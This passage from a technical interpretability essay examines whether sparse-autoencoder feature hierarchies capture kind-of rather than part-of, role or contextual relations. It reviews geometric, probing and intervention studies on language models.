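| hash browns, potatoes | co-activation in a Top-K SAE | made-of |
| John Coltrane, jazz | co-activation in a Top-K SAE | shared topic |

Grandien and colleagues use a broad relation because they want to make large dictionaries easier to explore and to let someone adjust a whole group of features at once. A person trying to steer a model away from tennis would probably want to include rackets and serves, which a strict kind-of hierarchy would leave out. But steering a model away from swimming pools through the "pool" feature would also affect billiards.

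Muchane and colleagues mainly want to reconstruct the network's activity more accurately while keeping the features interpretable. They cite the placement of Stanford under the Bay Area as a success because the structure shows how the two are related. Peng and colleagues meant their graphs only to illustrate containment.

The broad relation is harder to defend when researchers describe it in stricter terms. Luo and colleagues say they designed HSAE so that its links reflect "semantic subsumption", although they accept that some features do not fit a taxonomy. Cao and colleagues compare the parent-child link to inheritance in object-oriented programming, where a narrower class receives the properties of the class above it. Taken literally, these descriptions imply that the child has every property its parent's concept guarantees, which would mislead readers about several of the published examples.

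Grandien and colleagues describe a concept hierarchy as a knowledge graph whose edges all have the same meaning. A more general knowledge graph would store a relation with each edge. It could then record Stanford as a place within the Bay Area and pass on properties only along kind-of edges. None of these methods labels its edges this way. One graph has 114,762 edges, which makes labelling by hand impractical, so most of the labels would have to come from automated tests.

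## Tests that use the geometry of representations

An automated test could compare the positions of the vectors. "Trout" and "fish" can have the same co-activation counts as "keel" and "boat", but the vectors in the two pairs might be arranged differently. Researchers have looked for such differences mainly in the vectors that language models use for words, because databases such as WordNet already record which words name kinds and which name parts.

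### A right angle between a parent and the step to its child

A language model chooses its next token by comparing a vector for the text so far with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The higher the score, the more probable the token.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked what the vector for a concept such as *fish* should look like in this space. Adding it to the text's vector should make fish words more probable, but it should not favour "trout" over "salmon". From this requirement they derived a condition on the vectors of a parent concept and its child:

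$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}) = 0.$$

A dot product of zero means two vectors are at right angles, so the step from parent to child must be at a right angle to the parent.

Suppose that "trout" has the vector (1, 0), "salmon" has (0, 1), and there are no other fish words. The vector for *fish* is then (0.5, 0.5), and adding it raises both words' scores by 0.5. The vector for *trout* is (1, 0), and adding it raises the score of "trout" without changing the score of "salmon". The step from *fish* to *trout* is (0.5, −0.5), and its dot product with *fish* is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If the *fish* vector were instead (0.8, 0.2), adding it would raise the score of "trout" more than that of "salmon", and the dot product would be 0.12.

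Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues whitened the space, rescaling it so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. They tested the condition in Gemma-2B on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The remaining words scored about as high on that vector as the theory predicts, while random words scored near zero. The differences between child and parent vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors.

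These results concern only the model's output layer. They also depend on a weak definition of hierarchy, in which one concept falls under another if its set of words is contained in the other's set. The definition doesn't require this containment to be necessary, so the derivation would work equally well for a set of keel words contained in a set of boating words.

### The same right angle in nonsense categories

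In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the blogger 7vik soon tried the method on categories that should not form a hierarchy. Groups of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", produced plots much like those for animals. The directions for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one might expect them to be opposite.

A follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, explains why this can happen. Replacing "trout" and "salmon" in the example above with "toaster" and "penguin" changes none of the numbers, because the calculation needs only word vectors at right angles to one another. Whitening pushes the vectors towards that arrangement, and can achieve it exactly if the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so its vectors can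 only come close. But random directions in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. The follow-up reports the same patterns even for random vectors from an untrained model.

Kiho Park replied in the comments on the first post that high dimensions alone cannot explain the result. The condition requires the step from parent to child to be at a right angle to the parent, and for unrelated vectors it is not. If the parent is (1, 0) and the child is (0, 1), the step is (−1, 1), and its cosine similarity with the parent is −0.71. In the revised experiments, randomly chosen parents gave cosine similarities away from zero.

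However, words shared between a parent category and its child do produce the right angle. Park and colleagues still found it after shuffling the word vectors, so that a child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". When they drew the training words for parent and child separately, the right angle disappeared from the shuffled categories but remained in the real ones.

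This last control is the best evidence in the exchange. It suggests that the vectors for fish words share something that also holds for fish words outside the sample. But nonsense categories are a weak comparison for telling kind-of from part-of, because the vectors for words for the parts of a boat may share something too.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the right angle without assuming that a model treats hierarchies specially. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They fit the strength of this tendency for two words *d* links apart as proportional to $e^{-1.235d}$, so each further link multiplies the strength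 by about 0.29.

Nava and Wyart then built artificial word vectors from the formula alone. The steps from parent to child were nearly at right angles to the parents, as in Gemma 2B, and assigning parents at random broke the pattern in both cases. The theory also predicts that the main directions of variation separate broad groups before narrow ones. In a small hierarchy of organisms, plants should split from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, an older method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence.

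Nava and Wyart's formula depends only on the distance between two words in a tree, whatever the links mean. If "boat", "hull" and "keel" co-occur in the same graded way as words in a tree of kinds, a tree of parts should produce the same right angles. Nava and Wyart did not test a tree of parts, but if the prediction holds, right angles can't distinguish parts from kinds any better than co-activation counts can.

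*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a related result that goes beyond ordinary categories, in which the vectors for three languages from one family form a triangle roughly at a right angle to the family's own vector. German is a member of the Germanic family, but a text in German is also a kind of text in a Germanic language, and the right angle would fit either relation.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes representing concepts by their attributes instead of by sets of words. Each attribute has a boundary in the space, and a concept is the region where all of its attributes apply. A narrower concept has more attributes, so its region lies inside the broader one's. This is much closer to inheritance than sets of words are. A trout has every attribute that all fish share, but a keel cannot carry passengers, so an accurate region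 for *boat* would exclude it. A good test of the proposal would be to check whether the real vectors for keels fall outside that region.

### Asking Llama 2 about parts and wholes

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, studied part-whole pairs directly. They took the pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and from lists of properties that people had given for common objects. They tested Llama 2 7B, its chat version and GPT-4, all from 2023, so current models would probably do better on the questions.

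Each model was asked questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" If it answered correctly, it was asked the same question with the nouns swapped: "Is the car a part of the wheel?" A pair counted as known only if the model got both right. On the ConceptNet pairs, GPT-4 scored 69 per cent when answering questions and 66 per cent when judging statements. The Llama models scored around chance or well below it, though they had mostly done well on the unswapped questions.

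Listing parts was much easier. In a sample that Proietti and Lenci checked by hand, 97.5 per cent of the parts GPT-4 listed were correct. When they turned GPT-4's lists into questions, it answered correctly in both orders for only 81 per cent of the pairs. The models also sometimes listed particular temples, such as Luxor, as parts of "temple", which confuses part-of with instance-of.

Questions test a model's ability to follow instructions as well as its knowledge, so Proietti and Lenci also compared the probabilities that the Llama models gave to whole sentences. "The wheel is a part of the car" should be more probable than "The car is a part of the wheel". The correct order was more probable in about 75 per cent of cases, while the result for pairs of unrelated objects was near 50 per cent, as expected.

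### A direction for "part of"

The same study looked for a single direction that leads from wholes to their parts. An earlier test had included part-whole pairs among 27 relations, and they were the only ones without a clear direction, but it used just 13 of them. Proietti and Lenci used 1,742. They averaged the differences between the word vectors:

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\gamma(\text{part}_i) - \gamma(\text{whole}_i)\bigr).$$

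For each part-whole pair, they averaged the differences between part and whole across all the other pairs, then took the dot product of that average with the pair's own difference. If every part differed from its whole in the same way, these products would all be high. Around 70 per cent were positive, but only 10 to 14 per cent were higher than the highest value for random pairs.

The results were much clearer within a class of objects. These are the average dot products for the chat version's output vectors:

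| Pairs from | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Proietti and Lenci conclude that the vectors encode "part of a vehicle" and "part of a mammal" but no general part-whole relation. The lack of a general direction is unsurprising because the word "part" covers many relations.

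The directions within classes are less well supported. The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so many of the differences subtract the same vector and will align for that reason alone. If every word had a unit vector orthogonal to all the others, the vectors would hold no information about parts. Even then, if no part appeared twice, a vehicle pair would have an average product of about 0.13 with the vehicle direction and 0 with the bird direction.

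Repeated wholes can't be the full explanation, because the bird pairs involve 17 different birds and have the highest average. But the vectors for different birds are probably similar, and birds share parts such as wings and beaks. Proietti and Lenci also suspect that similarity between the wholes explains much of the result. For a stricter check, one could compute the vehicle direction without the boat pairs, for example, and then test it on parts that only boats have.

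### A probe for six relations

A part-whole relation could be present in the vectors without having a direction of its own. In July 2026, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested for this with a more flexible probe. (They are a different group from Cao and colleagues, who developed Tree SAE.) Their probe is bilinear, which means that it multiplies the entries of one word's vector by those of the other's. For words *w* and *v* with vectors $e_w$ and $e_v$, the score for a relation *r* is

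$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v,$$

where $W_r$ is a grid of numbers that the probe learns for that relation. The relation with the highest score is the probe's answer.

Suppose that "keel" is (1, 0) and "boat" is (0, 1), and consider two possible grids for the relation "the second word names the whole of the first":

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

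With *W*, "keel, boat" scores 1 and "boat, keel" scores 0. With *W*′, both orders score 1, so the score shows that the words are related but not which one is the part and which is the whole.

The words came from SemCor, a collection of 352 articles in which annotators had marked the WordNet sense of each noun. The marked senses matter because a word like "window" has different relations in different senses. Cao, Yamada and colleagues took each word's vector from the model's last layer as the model read the sentence. They used only direct links from WordNet, excluded pairs that occurred in the same sentence, and included each pair in only one order.

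They also made sure that training and test pairs had no words in common. If "body" and "leg" were in the training pairs, for example, neither word could appear in the test, even in the plural. In an earlier study of the model BERT, a probe for broader kinds was over 90 per cent accurate when the narrower word was in its training data, but below 60 per cent when neither word was.

A probe can also score well by learning which relations are common. To correct for this, the researchers trained identical probes on random vectors and subtracted their scores. The table gives the corrected results for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe that finds every case of a relation and identifies none falsely has an F1 of 1. Directionality is the share of pairs for which the probe gives the right relation in one order and the reverse relation when the words are swapped.

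| What the second word is to the first | Example | Pairs of senses | F1 | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broader kind (hypernym) | robin, bird | 3,571 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| narrower kind (hyponym) | bird, robin | 3,573 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| whole (holonym) | leg, body | 353 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| part (meronym) | body, leg | 354 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| synonym | sofa, couch | 1,637 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| antonym | day, night | 137 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
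| unrelated | keel, Tuesday | 500,000 | 0.46 | not applicable |

The F1 scores are low but positive for both kinds and parts, so word vectors hold some information about which relation applies. Co-activation counts cannot distinguish the relations when pairs have identical counts. Llama scored higher on all four of these relations than the other two language models, ModernBERT and LLaDA, and fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. FastText still reached 0.12 for broader kinds and 0.14 for wholes.

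Kinds and parts differ much more in directionality, the share of pairs the probe gets right in both word orders. Before the correction, Llama's probe had an F1 of 0.49 and a directionality of 25 per cent for broader kinds, compared with 0.32 and 7 per cent for wholes. F1 and directionality are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but swapping the words seems to hurt the probe's performance far more for parts than for kinds. The probe can detect some part-whole pairs, but it rarely identifies the whole correctly in both orders.

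This may be a weakness of the probe rather than the vectors. The probe learns one grid for "whole" and another for "part", and the two should be mirror images, but nothing in the training forces them to be. Each grid has nearly 17 million entries for Llama, and the probe learned the part-whole grids from about a tenth as many pairs of senses as the grids for kinds. Training on equal numbers of pairs would show how much of the gap remains. The directionality score also doesn't distinguish between two possible errors after a swap: the probe may have predicted "whole" both times, or it may have classified the swapped pair as unrelated.

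### Longer chains and missing context

Kind-of links should hold along a chain of any length. Cao, Yamada and colleagues trained the probe only on direct links, such as *gym* under *building*, and tested it on words two to nine links apart. For Llama, the corrected F1 stayed above 0.10 up to six links but fell below zero at nine, meaning the probe did worse than one trained on random vectors. They suggest that very general words such as "object" appear in contexts that have little in common with those of "gym". The probe may therefore be detecting similarity between a word and its near neighbours in the hierarchy rather than subsumption itself. The researchers did not test chains of part-of links.

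They also tested how much of the information came from the word itself and how much from the surrounding text. To hide the word in Llama, they used the vector of the token just before it. In ModernBERT and LLaDA, which read in both directions, they replaced the word with a mask. To remove the context, they changed the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from others. In one version each token could attend only to itself, and in another it attended equally to every token. They then trained new probes on the altered vectors.

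Llama depended more on the word than on the context. Its F1 for broader kinds fell by an average of 0.17 without the word and 0.06 without proper context. For wholes, it fell by 0.15 and 0.10. On the longer chains, hiding the word lowered Llama's score for broader kinds by 0.24, while removing the context raised it by 0.07. ModernBERT and LLaDA depended more on the context, especially for wholes, where ModernBERT's F1 fell by 0.03 without the word and 0.13 without the context. One passage in the paper reverses this pattern, but the paper's tables and abstract support the pattern described here.

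### From word vectors to learned features

These tests show what a researcher can decode from word vectors. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researcher has to change the input or the network to find out whether the network uses it.

These tests also can't yet tell us anything about roles. WordNet uses the same link for kinds and for many roles, so a probe trained on its links learns a mixture of the two. The word pairs also can't be used to test rigidity, which requires following one individual into and out of a role. Nor do the tests cover contextual dependence, because the unrelated pairs were random nouns, which seldom share a setting. Pairs that do share one, such as "cow" and "field", would be harder to reject.

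If the right-angle test were applied to the directions in a sparse autoencoder, a true kind-of pair would pass only when its features had stopped firing together. In the earlier example of absorption, the activity on "short" was *s* + *h*, with *s* for "starts with S" and *h* for the rest. If both features fire on "short", the narrower feature has the direction *h*. The step from the parent is then *h* − *s*, and its dot product with *s* is −1, so the pair fails. If the narrower feature has absorbed the parent, its direction is *s* + *h*, the step is *h* and the dot product is 0, so the pair passes. Comparing the network's average activity on inputs where each concept applies would avoid this problem, because that average does not depend on how the dictionary splits the activity into features.

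A bilinear probe could take pairs of feature directions in place of pairs of words. It would need labelled examples of all four relations, with every pair also tested in reverse. A large dictionary may contain several features for trout, and these would all have to go in the training set or all in the test set.

Each kind-of pair should also be matched with a part-of pair that has the same containment and lift, so that the probe could not succeed by recovering those two statistics from the geometry. Random directions would again serve as a control. Labelling the pairs would probably take the most work, since a label such as "fast food" can be read in more than one way.

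## Tests that change the input or the network

A researcher can change the inputs that reach a parent and child feature, or change the network's activity while it processes an input. New inputs show whether the two features come apart when their concepts do. An intervention on the activity shows whether the output depends on either feature. The definitions of the four relations suggest six tests:

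- Unusual setting: move the child's concept somewhere it rarely appears, such as a cow into a kitchen.
- One individual over time: follow the same thing while its relations to other things change.
- Scrambling: cut up a picture of the whole and shuffle the pieces, or show a part by itself.
- Fixed topic: recompute containment on inputs that all share a topic.
- New property: teach the network an invented fact about the parent and ask whether it holds of the child.
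- Swap: remove the parent feature's contribution, or replace it with another one, and read the output.

Researchers have run versions of the last two on language models. The first four are proposals, not reports of experiments.

### Four pairs and six tests

The table gives the expected results for one pair of each relation, assuming that each feature fires exactly when its content is present.

| Test | trout, fish (kind-of) | keel, boat (part-of) | goalkeeper, person (role) | cow, field (contextual dependence) |
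|---|---|---|---|---|
| unusual setting | "fish" stays on for a trout on a kitchen scale | "boat" goes off for a keel in a workshop | "person" stays on for a goalkeeper at a bus stop | "field" goes off for a cow in a kitchen |
| one individual over time | both stay on | "boat" goes off once the keel is in a scrapyard | "goalkeeper" goes off when she retires, "person" stays on | "field" goes off when the cow goes indoors |
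| scrambling | both go off | "boat" goes off, "keel" stays on | both go off | "cow" goes off, "field" stays on |
| fixed topic | containment stays at 1 | containment drops, lift stays above 1 | containment stays at 1 | lift falls to 1 |
| new property of the parent | trout have it | keels need not | goalkeepers have it | cows need not |
| swap of the parent's contribution | facts about all fish change | facts about what the keel belongs to change | facts about all people change | facts about the scene change |

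These invented counts illustrate the fixed-topic test. Among 1,000 photographs of market stalls, 300 show fish and 50 show trout. All 50 trout photographs also show fish, so containment is 1. Among 1,000 photographs of workshops, 100 show boats, 20 show keels and 12 show both. The containment of "keel" in "boat" is only 0.6, but the lift is 6, because boats appear in 60% of the photographs with keels and 10% of all the workshop photographs. For cows and fields, the lift should fall to 1 among photographs of farms, as it did for "rigging" and "sea" among passages about sailing.

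Three tests together can separate all four relations, though no single test can. The first is to teach the network a new property of the broader category. The property should pass from fish to trout (kind-of) and from people to goalkeepers (role), but not from boats to keels (part-of) or from fields to cows (context). Following one individual over time separates role from kind-of, because a person can stop being a goalkeeper but a fish can't stop being a trout. Scrambling the image separates part-of from context, because a shuffled picture of a field still shows grass, whereas a shuffled picture of a boat no longer shows a boat.

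Real features will give less clear results. An image network might recognise boats from their parts wherever those parts lie, so "boat" would stay on for the scrambled picture. This would show how the network detects boats, but keels would still be parts of boats. Absorption can also switch "fish" off for a trout in any setting, so a researcher should first check that the parent feature fires on ordinary examples of the child.

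### Interchange interventions

The swap test needs an exact prediction of what the network should do after the swap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to make one. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that could explain the network's answers and matches each of the algorithm's variables to some part of the network's activity. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, and overwrites the matched part with the value it has on another input, the source. If the network and the algorithm always give the same answers after the same swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but represents the causes correctly.

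For example, suppose a network answers questions such as "Fish are daxable. Are trout daxable?", where "daxable" is an invented word. A possible algorithm has two variables. *K* is 1 if the second noun names a kind of the first, and *M* is 1 if both sentences mention the same property. The answer is yes only if both are 1. Suppose also that the network's activity consists of two numbers,

$$h_1 = K + M, \qquad h_2 = K - M,$$

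and that it answers yes when $h_1$ is above 1.5.

The base is "Boats are daxable. Are keels daxable?" It has *K* = 0 and *M* = 1, so the activity is (1, −1) and the answer is no. The source is "Fish are daxable. Do trout have feps?" It has *K* = 1 and *M* = 0, so the activity is (1, 1) and the answer is also no. Giving the base the source's value of *K* makes both variables 1, so the algorithm predicts a yes, meaning the network should now treat keels as a kind of boat.

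Overwriting $h_1$ alone changes nothing, because $h_1$ is 1 on both inputs. Neither number represents *K* by itself, but *K* has the direction (1, 1) and *M* has the direction (1, −1). If the researcher overwrites only the part of the activity along (1, 1), the activity becomes (2, 0) and the network answers yes, as predicted. In a real network, researchers don't know the direction beforehand, so they use distributed alignment search to learn it from examples.

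Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. In this example, swapping along (1, 1) gives the right answer for all 16 combinations of values, while swapping $h_1$ alone gives it for 12, an accuracy of 0.75. Leaving the network untouched also scores 0.75, because many swaps should not change the answer, so the accuracy means little without a baseline.

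### Passing a new property from a category to its members

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, ran this kind of experiment on four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They told each model that one category was "daxable" and asked whether another was too. Because the property was invented, the models could not recall the answer.

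The questions used 2,016 kind-of pairs, such as *toy* and *doll*, and the same number of pairs with no kind-of link. In half of the unrelated pairs the two concepts were as similar as possible, and in the other half they were as dissimilar as possible. This split matters because people extend a property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, so a model could do well just by judging similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues measured similarity both from word vectors and from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

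The models output "yes" for kinds and "no" for other pairs in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. They also output "no" in at least 83 per cent of cases when the question switched to a different property. But their tendency to output "yes" correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 on the odd-one-out measure and 0.26 to 0.42 on the word vectors.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of each model's activity that represents "B is a kind of A". They trained distributed alignment search on 3,000 questions and tested it on the rest. The swap worked best at the last token of the second noun, in the early to middle layers. They also tested it on a harder set, in which the kind-of pairs are dissimilar and the other pairs are similar, so judging by similarity would give the wrong answer. The table uses the odd-one-out measure.

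| Model | Correct answers without a swap | Swap accuracy, all pairs | Swap accuracy, harder pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The fall was smaller with word-vector similarity, from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle taxonomy with similarity. That seems right for the models as a whole, but the swaps do not show where the entanglement arises. Swap accuracy on all pairs is almost the same as the models' ordinary accuracy, so if the models also do worse on the harder questions without a swap, some of the fall comes from their usual errors.

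As a control, they trained the same search to produce the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". The control always scored lower, so the search was not just forcing whatever output it had been trained to produce.

The experiment provides less evidence about parts. At least one of the similar but unrelated pairs was a part and its whole, *headlight* and *vehicle*, but the results don't separate such pairs from others, like *bee* and *bird*. "Daxable" is also a poor property for testing parts, because it could stand for something that parts share with their wholes, such as being in Norway. An invented rule about how many passengers a vehicle may seat would work better.

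### Teaching a taxonomy during training

The models in that study learned the new property from the prompt. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, October 2026) put new properties in the training data instead. It used eight invented things, arranged in a tree with three levels of branching. Things on the same branch shared invented properties, and the deeper the branch, the more they shared. All the names were made up, as in the sentence "bisder chubbles bragely", so they were new to the models.

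Sobotka and colleagues mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The sentences made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens. One property appeared with only one of the eight things. After training, when given that thing's nearest relative, the models assigned this property a higher probability than the properties of more distant things. The difference disappeared without the shared properties. Clustering the internal vectors of the 1-billion-weight OLMo model also recovered the whole tree.

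This tests grouping rather than inheritance, because the new property passed between siblings and no sentence named a category above them. Keels and masts also share properties, such as being found on boats, so a similar experiment could make a property spread among the parts of one whole. A test of inheritance would need training text that names each branch and states the new property of the branch without mentioning its members.

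Unexpectedly, larger models tended to extend the property less than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data. They also memorised the individual facts faster, which Sobotka and colleagues suggest reduced their need to rely on categories. A large model that fails to extend a newly taught property may therefore still have the category. This tendency to extend the property also faded once the invented sentences stopped, so the timing of the test matters.

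### Removing and amplifying groups of features

Co-activation can also find groups of features to intervene on. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries. They linked features in neighbouring layers when their activation strengths across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features that fire on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. The remaining features formed connected groups, including one for China and another for capital cities.

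Removing the China group from a question about China's capital made other countries' capitals the most likely answers, with "Madrid" at 39 per cent, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". When the capital group was removed instead, the most likely answers were words such as "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12 per cent.

They also replaced one group with another. Removing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group gave "Abuja". Removing the capital group and amplifying the language group gave "Chinese", and making both changes gave "English", Nigeria's official language. They repeated the experiment with single-word translations and with changes to verbs, such as putting them in the past tense. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

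| Task | New country, word or verb | New question about it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| country facts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| word translation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| changes to verbs | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Switching to a verb's first letter worked 81 per cent of the time, but switching to its synonym, antonym or past tense never did. The labels were unreliable even where the edits worked. For example, none of the features in the groups for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

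These results show that features that fire together can jointly affect the output, a much stronger claim than co-activation alone supports, but they do not show how the features' concepts are related. Replacing the country worked about equally well for capitals (0.98) and currencies (0.93), even though Beijing is a place in China and the yuan is merely used there. The method may also miss parent features, because it excludes features that fire on more than 1 per cent of text before forming groups, and a broad feature such as "living thing" could easily exceed that limit.

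The Madrid result suggests a useful version of the swap test for kind-of pairs. If a model has to name the animal in a passage about trout, removing its "trout" features should leave it naming some other fish. With a part-of pair such as keel and boat, removing the "keel" features while the model reads a passage about keels should not leave it naming some other boat.

### Wiring for any of several cases, or for parts together

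Another approach is to look at how the network computes the parent. Any trout or salmon is a fish, so a network could compute "fish" as *any of these cases*. A car needs several parts in the right places, so it could compute "car" as *all of these parts in this arrangement*.

The two computations can look very similar inside a network. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, subtracts a fixed offset and sets negative results to zero:

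| Inputs present | Offset of 0.5 (any of) | Offset of 1.5 (all of) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns use the same weights and differ only in the offset. The neuron can also depend on how the parts are arranged if its inputs are specific to places in the picture, such as "window in the upper half" and "wheel in the lower half". A picture of a car cut up and shuffled would then fail to activate it.

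*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early study of image networks, found circuits of both sorts by tracing the connections between neurons in Inception v1. Car detectors drew on detectors for wheels and windows, and dog-head detectors drew on detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also had separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which it joined to detect heads in any pose. A left-facing dog head is a kind of dog head only in the way that a large rock is a kind of rock, but the wiring is still the any-of type.

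However, wiring alone cannot establish which relation holds. A network could compute "boat" from any one of *keel*, *mast* or *sail*, because each usually indicates a boat, and this would be any-of wiring between a whole and its parts. Conversely, "red triangle" requires both "red" and "triangle", which is all-of wiring, yet a red triangle is a kind of triangle. The researcher has to know both what the inputs stand for and how the network combines them.

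One circuit in Inception v1 seemed to fit neither pattern. A car feature fed into a set of dog neurons, which Olah and colleagues took as evidence that the network was storing the car across unrelated neurons to save space. Cammarata, who had helped find the circuit, now rejects that reading and explains the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition. If the network had stored the car in the dog neurons, later neurons should recover it from that combination, but Cammarata found none that do.

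The well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts has been similarly reinterpreted. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape common to both. If so, "cat face or car front" is the wrong label. Both would be cases of one broader concept, *thing with a V shape*, though neither is a kind of the other. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University objects that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch.

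Cammarata also describes neurons whose cases form a chain. One detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An any-of circuit for this neuron would be easy to read, but no single concept covers all of its cases, except perhaps a list of them. In larger versions of the network, neurons for specific cars replace the neuron that covers many kinds of car. So if a network has no any-of circuit for "car", it may only be too small to separate the cases.

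### What makes a neuron fire and what it contributes

The hierarchies discussed so far mostly record when features fire. But when a neuron in a language model fires, it also adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the activity that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines only the size and sign of the vector added.

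*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a companion study for Anthropic, examined these contributions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel, traditionally attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron contributes the word "John". The two topics seem unrelated if only the inputs are considered, and an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

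A co-activation graph might place this neuron beneath both "computer security" and "Bible". Its contribution suggests that a shared word links the two, as "pool" links swimming and billiards. Neither the program nor the evangelist is a kind or a part of the other, and sharing a name doesn't let either inherit the other's properties.

Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They used the J-lens, a method that estimates which words a vector inside the model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to this estimate, and they have built a less noisy version. The John example is easy to check by hand, but the 1 per cent figure depends more on the J-lens.

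In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) reached a compatible result by tracing connections in a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. For each neuron, they looked at which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and sorted its uses into groups, or modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, which a label based on its usual inputs would miss.

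They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they tested raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. If SAE features behave the same way, edges that rest on weak activations, like the one that put political words beneath a time feature, probably have little effect on the network's output. This is a reason to weight an edge by its effect on the output as well as by how often the two features fire together.

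In one study, written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. Testing a hierarchy needs a harder comparison, because telling a passage about trout from a random passage does not require distinguishing trout from fishing rods.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 models. At the same cost in loss, the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one, 21.5 per cent compared with 37.9. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Individual neurons may be readable, as the Goodfire and Anthropic studies suggest, while tracing all the wiring behind one parent feature remains a very large job.

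Measuring contributions could also recover links that don't show up in firing patterns. The "short" feature that Chanin and colleagues studied still contributed "starts with S" after absorption, so a graph based on contributions could keep that edge. Identifying which relation the edge stands for would still require the inheritance or scrambling test, because a "keel" feature may also contribute something of "boat".

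### When an intervention misleads

An edited network can enter a state that no ordinary input produces. Deng and colleagues replaced the activity at each layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and amplified some features by an amount they had tuned. If the model then names the wrong capital, it may be computing the answer in its usual way, or it may be reacting to an unusually large change in its activity. Interchange interventions reduce this problem because every value they insert comes from a real input, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. For example, no ordinary sentence leads a model to treat keels as boats while the rest of its activity concerns keels. Swaps of the same size along random directions would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

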